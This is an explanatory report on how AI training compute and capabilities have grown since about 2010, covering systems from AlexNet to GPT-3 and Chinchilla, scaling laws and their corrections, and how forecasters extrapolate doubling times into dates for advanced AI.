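# The growth of AI capabilities since the first frontier labs, and what its pace says about when advanced AI could arrive

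## The labs, the measures, and how a pace becomes a date

The abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have grown quickly since about 2010, and so has the computing power that companies use to train them. Some of this growth follows fairly regular trends, which researchers, forecasters and the companies extend to estimate when AI could match or exceed people at most intellectual work. People in the field call these estimates timelines, and those published in 2026 range from 2027 to the end of the century.

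Most of the systems this report covers come from frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the aim of "solving intelligence". Google bought it in 2014, and it is now Google DeepMind. OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a return. Its backers had pledged $1 billion, of which it expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" in the next few years. Anthropic, which dates its founding to the beginning of 2021, announced $124 million of funding and the aim of building large AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust". Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who lead it, had both been vice-presidents at OpenAI, and at least nine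 more OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*.

OpenAI's founders gave no date for human-level AI in 2015. They thought it hard to predict when it might come within reach, because people had once expected solving chess to lead there, and the solution turned out to be a search over a huge number of moves that did not generalize. By March 2025, Anthropic had given an official date, telling the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical analysis of the claim, quotes the passage. Between the two statements, the field had acquired trends that people could extrapolate.

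### How a model is made, and what can grow

The models that these companies now build are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic containing billions or more of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, sets the weights by training the network to predict text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. The training program compares these probabilities with the fragment that came next, then shifts each weight slightly to make the right answer more probable. After trillions of such predictions, the network predicts text well, which has required it to learn a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning.

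Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts a problem many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer can be a person or another model, but RL works best on verifiable tasks, where a computer can quickly check the result, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests.

Running a trained model also takes computing power, known as inference compute. A model can use more of it on a question by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers also add software, known as scaffolding, that lets the model run commands, read the results and try again. They usually call a model with this software an agent. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) counts pretraining, RL, inference compute and agent scaffolding as the four drivers of recent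 progress. Having several drivers matters for forecasting because a slowdown in one need not slow overall progress.

All four depend on a few inputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and a company can raise it by buying more chips, buying faster ones or running them for longer. A company can also use more data or better data. Better methods let it reach the same performance with less compute, and the yearly reduction is called algorithmic efficiency. Researchers often multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. A lab that uses four times the compute of a reference year, with methods three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute. Money and staff contribute through the other inputs, since money buys chips and researchers find better methods.

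In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considered much the same list of causes when it tried to explain faster progress inside Anthropic. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR looked at extra computing power, a hiring spree, a large amount of new data and a research breakthrough. It also considered the research that AI systems do themselves, which hardly existed a few years earlier.

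### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

Suppose a lab trains a model with one unit of compute and doubles the amount every six months. It uses 4 units after one year, 16 after two and 1,024 after five. A lab that instead added one unit every six months would use 11 after five years. A quantity that doubles at a regular interval grows exponentially, and that interval is its doubling time.

On an ordinary chart tall enough to show 1,024, the value after three years (64) is only about 6% of the way up. The early years look flat and the last year looks very steep, although the rate of growth never changed. A logarithmic chart gives each doubling the same vertical distance, whether from 1 to 2 or from 512 to 1,024. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which readers can extend with a ruler. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a real change of pace shows up as a bend.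 But large errors look small on a logarithmic chart, because a point that is wrong by a factor of two is only one doubling away from its correct position.

Modest differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold, while one that doubles every four months grows 512-fold.

### What counts as advanced AI

Forecasts of advanced AI usually give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, but forecasters set different thresholds. OpenAI's 2015 announcement described human performance on "virtually every intellectual task". Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* uses an economic test, which is whether AI could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. Anthropic's "powerful AI" has to match or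 exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses AGI to mean a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most workers are not top experts, so a system could pass the economic test years before it passed the others.

Surveys of AI researchers instead collect forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group, drew 1,580 usable responses in December 2024 from people who had published at six leading venues. It defined HLMI as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The respondents' combined estimate gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, but the 50% date for when every occupation could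 be automated was 2098.

That gap is strange, because occupations consist of tasks. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), reports a similar gap in the previous round (2047 against 2116) and attributes it to deployment, since full automation of labor requires economic adoption as well as capability. But the question as Portfolio gives it asks when occupations *could* be automated, and the researchers who ran the survey say the size of the gap is unexplained, though wording and definitions likely contribute. In the 2023 round, answers also shifted a great deal depending on whether the question asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year at a given probability. The AI Futures Project, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), infers that most experts have not thought much about the matter, which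 is probably fair. At the least, we have no good reason to treat one of the two dates, 2042 and 2098, as a considered estimate and the other as a mistake.

The AI Futures Project defines its own, narrower milestones by what a company would choose. Under the definition in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an automated coder (AC) exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice is hypothetical, so no company has to lay anyone off. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The two milestones differ mainly in research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting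 experiments and learning from the results, which an AI could lack even if it could write all of a lab's code.

One person can therefore have several forecast dates at once. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had a median of November 2027 for the automated coder, meaning he thought it as likely as not to have arrived by then. His forecasts that month gave the superhuman AI researcher even odds of arriving before 2029, about a year later. His colleague Eli Lifland put the automated coder at January 2030 and the superhuman researcher also at around 2030, by his own account as quoted by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The two disagreed about when AI would automate coding, and apparently also about how soon a superhuman researcher would follow. Both have since moved their dates earlier.

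| Milestone | What has to be true | A forecast |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 (survey of December 2024, in Portfolio) |
| All occupations automatable | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 (same survey) |
| Powerful AI | Intellect at or above that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 (Anthropic, March 2025) |
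| Automated coder | A company would sooner lose its software engineers than its coding AI | November 2027 (Kokotajlo, August 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Automated researchers alone beat the best human team without AI | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo, August 2026) |
| TED-AI | AI equals or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) |

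All of these are abilities, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out that people also use "timelines" for the time until AI has some effect on the physical world, or until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Some forecasts are also conditional. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what happens if work proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, after finding that its members had not been clear about whether they allowed for government intervention. A pause would make such a date wrong without showing that the reasoning behind it was mistaken.

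### From a pace to a date

With the event fixed, the argument from pace is short. Take a measure of AI that grows exponentially. Find its present value and its doubling time, decide what value of the measure corresponds to the event (the threshold), and assume that the rate holds. Then:

**time = log₂(threshold / present value) × doubling time**

The number of doublings still to come is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the threshold and the present value. If the threshold is 32 times the present value, five doublings remain, because 2⁵ is 32. At six months each, they take two and a half years.

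In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the AI Futures Project applies this method to revenue. In late 2025 the frontier companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually, doubling every 5.9 months. The group sets the threshold at $100 trillion a year, reasoning that advanced AI would earn most of the world's income. That is 5,000 times the starting value, or 12.3 doublings, so at that pace revenue would reach the threshold in six years, at the end of 2031. The group concedes that the extrapolation is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, but gives the result some weight.

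In this example, the date depends more on the doubling time than on the threshold. Cutting the threshold tenfold, to $10 trillion, moves the date only about twenty months earlier, to the spring of 2030. If the threshold stays the same but revenue doubles once a year, the date moves to 2038. An error in the threshold or the present value adds or removes a few doublings, but an error in the doubling time changes the length of every doubling and therefore the entire wait.

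Lifland and colleagues use the same arithmetic on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 is what doubles. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that it would be 20 at the automated coder, and that the doubling time was five months. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. His actual median was half a year earlier, partly because he also used a fuller model in which AI's contribution to research makes the growth accelerate.

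The argument can fail in four places, one of which is the measure. Tracking a long trend requires a measure that works throughout, but benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) tend to saturate, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. Scores on the harder test that replaces it are not comparable with the old ones, as Second Thoughts explains. Since 2025, many forecasters have relied instead on the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

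Limits on chips, investment, recruitment or energy could lower the rate, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, could raise it.

The threshold is often a guess. Lifland and colleagues write that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The AI Futures Project reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo had lowered his own requirement earlier that year from three-year tasks to one-year tasks because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. With the four-month doubling time he was using, that revision alone moves the basic formula's date about six months earlier.

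Ramez Naam questions how well the measure reflects real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in practice than the benchmark trends imply.

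## 2010 to 2019: the first labs, and the finding that more computing power gave better results

The growth of training compute was the first trend that a frontier lab measured and projected forward. That growth rested on a belief that more compute gives better results, and most of the early evidence for that belief came from a few systems that appeared between 2012 and 2019.

### Pictures, video games and Go

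In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, a neural network that names the main object in a photograph. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million weights that learned from 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took five to six days and about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games that suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. Ilya Sutskever, one of the researchers, co-founded OpenAI three years later.

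Histories often date the start of deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, to AlexNet. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues prefer 2010, because researchers were already training large networks on GPUs by then, and speech recognition groups were turning to deep learning before AlexNet won its contest.

DeepMind's first well-known result needed very little compute. OpenAI later estimated the training at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly a two-hundredth of AlexNet's. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a network that learned old Atari video games directly from the image on the screen. For each possible joystick move, the network estimated how many points would follow. After a move, the training program compared that estimate with the points scored plus the network's estimate for the next screen,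 then adjusted the weights to narrow the difference. It also stored past moves and replayed them in random order, so that the network did not learn only from the last few seconds of play. The advance came from combining reinforcement learning with a deep network and owed little to scale. According to *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), a single set-up produced superhuman players of three games. A few other games proved much harder, and *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 Atari games to 2020.

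Go has too many possible continuations for the kind of search that had won at chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo therefore combined search with neural networks that proposed likely moves and judged who was winning, which let it ignore most continuations. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In a *Nature* paper on an earlier win over the European champion, DeepMind noted that people had thought such a feat was at least a decade away. Researchers who answered a survey a few months after the Lee match still expected general AI to take decades.

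AlphaGo first learned from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games between strong human players on an online Go server, according to DeepMind figures quoted in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018). It then improved by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used no human games and started from the rules and random moves. After about 2.5 million games against itself, by Carey's account, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

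Carey puts AlphaGo Zero's compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. DeepMind gave no total for the first AlphaGo, but it must have been much lower. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found that AlphaGo Zero and a sister system, AlphaGo Master, used over ten times as much compute as any model before them.

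### Compute that doubled every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) measured how fast the largest training runs had grown. It covers 15 systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. Where possible, the researchers counted the arithmetic directly. For example, AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, each of which is two operations. Training roughly triples this, because the program also has to work backwards through the network to adjust the weights. With 90 passes through 1.2 million images, the total is nearly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

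The other method multiplies the hardware's speed by its running time. AlexNet's two GPUs could each do 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second and ran for about five and a half days. If they averaged a third of their maximum speed, the total is again about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. For the other systems, OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough when the totals range so widely.

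From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, compute rose more than 300,000-fold, which is about 18 doublings in a little over five years, or one every 3.4 months. (The original post gave 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, and Carey used that figure.) Under Moore's law, the long-run tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double every two years, compute would have risen 7-fold in the same period. Better chips therefore explain only part of the growth. Most of it happened because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and companies were willing to pay for them.

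OpenAI thought the growth could go on for several more years, because the largest training runs used hardware that had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI acknowledged that cost and physics would eventually limit the growth, and that past trends cannot show how long a trend will last. Greg Brockman, another of its co-founders, made a bolder forecast to a committee of the US House of Representatives. He expected the growth to continue for five years on existing hardware technology, which would have taken it to about the middle of 2023.

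Carey objected in July 2018 that nobody could keep paying for this growth. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold about once a year, but the price of a given amount of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. He calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was therefore growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, starting from roughly $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. A company that spent $20 billion on one experiment, about the whole annual research budget of Amazon or Google, could stay on the trend for around 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could stay on it for 5 to 6 years if it spent 1% of GDP, as it had at the peak of the Manhattan Project. New hardware that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add another 3 to 4 years. Carey treated these figures as upper limits and said the trend might well stop sooner.

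Carey also compared the trend with the compute needed to simulate a human brain through eighteen years of childhood, one possible threshold for AGI. The estimates ranged from 200 to 7 × 10¹³ petaflop/s-days, with a middle estimate of 7 million, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years. Going from the lowest estimate to the highest takes 38 doublings, or eleven years even at 3.5 months each, so the choice of estimate matters more than the trend. AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times the lowest estimate, and it could only play Go. The comparison also assumed a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, which nobody had.

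AI Impacts published a further caution by Ben Garfinkel, who thought people should not be quick to take OpenAI's data as evidence that dramatically more capable systems were coming soon. He pointed to drug research, where spending has grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs has stayed steady. An input can grow quickly while progress stays slow. OpenAI's chart plotted only an input, so the company's claim that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many areas needed separate evidence.

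### GPT, GPT-2 and "The Bitter Lesson"

Some of that evidence came from language models. In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT, pretrained on the text of about 7,000 unpublished books. It used the transformer, a design from Google that processes all the words of a passage in parallel and so makes good use of GPUs. OpenAI then trained GPT a little further on labelled examples of each task, and GPT beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 language tests, including question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training GPT took about one petaflop/s-day of compute, almost two thousand times less than AlphaGo Zero.

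GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had largely the same design as the first GPT, but more than ten times the weights (1.5 billion) and training data (text from about 8 million web pages). It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. It could also answer questions about a passage, summarize and translate without any training on those tasks, although it did some of them badly. Its summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

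| System | What it could do | Training data | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Name objects in photographs | 1.3 million labelled photographs | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Atari network (2013) | Play several video games | Its own play | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Beat a top Go professional | 160,000 human games, then its own | Under a tenth of AlphaGo Zero's |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Beat AlphaGo | Its own games only | 1.6 × 10²³ |
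| GPT (2018) | Handle many language tasks after extra training on each | About 7,000 books | About 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Write passable prose, attempt tasks without extra training | 8 million web pages | Roughly 10²¹, by outside estimates |

Compute is a poor guide to ability across different kinds of system. GPT-2 used perhaps a hundredth of AlphaGo Zero's compute and could do a much wider range of things. The evidence that scale improves ability is stronger within one design. DeepMind changed both its training method and its compute between AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, so the improvement could have come from either. OpenAI kept GPT-2's design nearly fixed, trained it in four sizes, and found that the larger ones did better on most tasks. Four models is a small sample, but the comparison isolated the effect of scale better than any of the Go results did.

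A month after GPT-2 was announced, Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known statement of the belief in scale. Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained rules about words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then used even more computation and less built-in knowledge.

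Sutton argues that researchers add human knowledge because their computing power is roughly constant during a single project, which makes this the quickest way to improve a system. Over a somewhat longer time, computation becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it outperform those that rely on human knowledge. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use more computation without limit.

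The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human knowledge had only moved into the design and training of the systems. Designers of convolutional networks such as AlexNet built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose the architecture and training routine and label the examples. Where they left knowledge out, systems could make mistakes that no person would. One network for self-driving cars took a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, even though stop signs are red. Brooks also thought that relying on ever more computing power was unsustainable, because training had become too expensive for university departments, Moore's law was slowing, and a self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

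Sutton and Brooks disagree less than their exchange suggests, since Sutton had already granted that vision networks use convolution and certain other built-in regularities. They dispute whether the part that people build in shrinks as compute grows. In vision it did shrink somewhat. Rahman and colleagues note that by 2024 the best system on one hard object-recognition test was a very large vision transformer, a type of network that lacks most of the structure built into convolution. Brooks was right about who would be left out because of cost. Companies developed 71 of the 81 large models in the same dataset, and universities on their own developed two. Brooks also expected the expense to stop progress, which it has not done so far.

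Sutton's essay supports OpenAI's trend less than it may seem to. His argument assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper, as it had for decades. Most of the 300,000-fold rise came from companies multiplying their spending, which his argument doesn't cover, and his argument doesn't imply a date for advanced AI.

### What became of the projection

The record for training compute then stood for more than two years. Rahman and colleagues found no model of AlphaGo Zero's scale until 2020, when Google published its chatbot Meena. Even GPT-3, that year's most compute-intensive model, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to an analysis by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite.

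OpenAI's trend can be tested over a longer period by projecting it to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, 65 months after AlphaGo Zero. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled 19.1 times, growing about 570,000-fold from AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 × 10²³ operations to 9 × 10²⁸. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which makes the projection more than 4,000 times too high. Epoch labels its estimate low-precision, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, the projection would still be hundreds of times too high.

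Sevilla and colleagues had by then published slower rates. They gathered 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022 and fitted straight lines to them on a logarithmic chart. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. From 2010 it doubled about every six. They also separated out a group of unusually large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months. Starting again from AlphaGo Zero, the three rates give very different answers:

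| Doubling time | Growth in 65 months | Projected compute, March 2023 | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI) | 570,000-fold | 9 × 10²⁸ | Over 4,000 times too high |
| 5.7 months (Sevilla and colleagues, most models) | 2,700-fold | 4 × 10²⁶ | About 20 times too high |
| 9.9 months (Sevilla and colleagues, largest models) | 95-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | About 30% too low |

The ten-month rate does well, though it was estimated with the advantage of data up to early 2022. Applying the better-known six-month rate to the largest models would still have given a very inaccurate prediction.

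When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. The most likely explanation for this fast growth is that a few companies suddenly spent far more on flagship projects such as AlphaGo. The computing power used to train the largest models jumped to 100 to 1,000 times the existing trend, then grew at a more ordinary pace. Fitting a single line through the whole period counts that jump as part of the growth rate, so extrapolating the line assumes a similar jump every few years. Sevilla and colleagues favor this explanation but are not confident in it, because they first picked out the large models by eye and only afterwards found a statistical rule that selected them. They also list a shortage of chips from 2020, the difficulty of training one model across thousands of processors,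 and unpublished models as possible reasons for the slower growth that followed.

Carey's objection holds up well. By his figures for AlphaGo Zero's cost and for falling prices, a run on the 3.4-month trend in March 2023 would have cost between $250 billion and $2 trillion. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, also extrapolated the costs in their 2022 report *AI and Compute*. They concluded that the trend was unsustainable and might already have slowed.

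AI capabilities kept rising even though growth in training compute slowed sharply. A forecaster who had used the 3.4-month doubling to predict when training runs would reach some compute threshold would have been years early, and one who expected AI progress to stall when the doubling slowed would also have been wrong. Training compute still grew about 130-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4, and researchers were learning to do more with each operation. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year later with an eighth of the compute, and that the transformer surpassed a three-year-old translation system with 61 times less.

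## 2020 to 2022: scaling laws, and the first forecasts built on them

OpenAI's four sizes of GPT-2 had suggested that bigger language models do better. A year later, the company's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave a formula for how much better. The team trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion weights on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and predicts), then tested each model on text it had not seen.

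They scored the models by loss, a measure of prediction error. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and a model's score is the average over all tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻³, or 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. A model that always predicted the next token with certainty would score 0.

When the researchers divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss followed a power law:

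**L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)⁰·⁰⁵**

Here C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11% whether the budget rises from 1 to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss given by the formula | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
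| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 19% |

Returns diminish steeply, since halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. At the ten-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues later found for the largest models, compute grows tenfold about every 33 months, and each tenfold increase would cut a lab's loss by 11%. But the relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of breaking down, so a company deciding whether to pay for a much larger model could now estimate its loss in advance.

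Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the other inputs. Doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by about 5%, as long as data and compute were plentiful. The network's design mattered much less. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and about the same number of weights.

They also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. With ten times the compute, a lab should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. They favored larger models even though, in their own fits, the loss falls faster with extra data than with extra weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model learns more from each token, so it reaches a given loss after training on less text.

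### GPT-3

Four months later OpenAI acted on the result. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The researchers reasoned that if loss fell smoothly with scale, the ability to pick up a task from its description might also improve with scale.

Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb for training compute makes GPT-3's easy to estimate. The network does two operations per weight for each token, and training triples that, as it did for AlexNet. Compute is therefore roughly 6 × weights × tokens. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so:

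**6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations**

That is about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, some 300 times the outside estimates for GPT-2 and 1.5 to 2 times those for AlphaGo Zero.

The first GPT needed extra training for each task, but GPT-3 could do a task from a prompt containing a description and between 10 and 100 worked examples, with no change to its weights. On a trivia test, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat those of systems that were trained specifically for the test and also had to answer from memory. On a test of questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 85 out of 100, up from GPT-2's 55. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions and found that worked examples often helped the larger ones more. GPT-3 still struggled with some reading tests and with judging whether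 one sentence follows from another.

### Chinchilla: smaller models, more data

Other labs also spent mainly on size. By early 2022 DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, yet both had trained on about as many tokens as GPT-3. Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. They worked at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

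**L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ**

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

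A compute budget fixes the product of N and D, so a lab can raise one only by lowering the other. Because the two exponents are close, a lab with more compute should raise both at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, it should use roughly 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as many tokens.

The published constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of DeepMind's charts and found that the published formula fitted them badly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the third term by about 13%. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per weight, although DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366,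 which imply about 20 tokens per weight, in line with the other two methods. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later found that the model sizes DeepMind had reported were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that this had almost no effect on the ratio.

DeepMind tested its advice by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the weights and more than four times the data. The corrected formula shows where each model lost accuracy:

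| Model | Weights | Tokens | Tokens per weight | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.01 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The GPT-3 row is approximate because the constants come from DeepMind's training text. Still, too little data raised the loss of GPT-3 and Gopher more than twice as much as too few weights did. Gopher used nearly twice GPT-3's compute, but its loss was less than 0.01 lower.

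Kaplan and colleagues had reached different advice partly because of how they trained their models. Training programs adjust the weights in large steps at first and smaller steps later, and a model does best if the steps shrink just as the data runs out. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Most of their models were also very small. They had noticed that their laws would eventually conflict, because if data grew as slowly as they advised, the compute law would give a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten, and thought it was still many orders of magnitude away, but within months GPT-3 had used more than a third of that amount.

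Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, GPT-3 got 43.9%, Gopher 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Chinchilla also costs less to run because it is smaller. The comparison rests on only two large models, but it gave labs a strong reason to look for more text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should train on about 4 trillion tokens and one with a trillion weights on 21 trillion, which raised the question of how long the supply of text would last.

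### What the laws leave out

By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 1% lower than Gopher's, yet its MMLU score was more than seven points higher. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a large body of text, and few of them depend on any one skill, so a model could learn to add three-digit numbers without changing the average much. Kaplan and colleagues had warned of this. They compared the loss to economic growth, whose smooth total doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

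In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) describe abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. They call these abilities emergent. Performance stays close to random guessing over a wide range of training compute and then climbs. GPT-3 models could add and subtract three-digit numbers once trained with about 2 × 10²² operations, but needed 3 × 10²³ for four and five digits. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, only started to beat ordinary prompting at about 10²³ operations.

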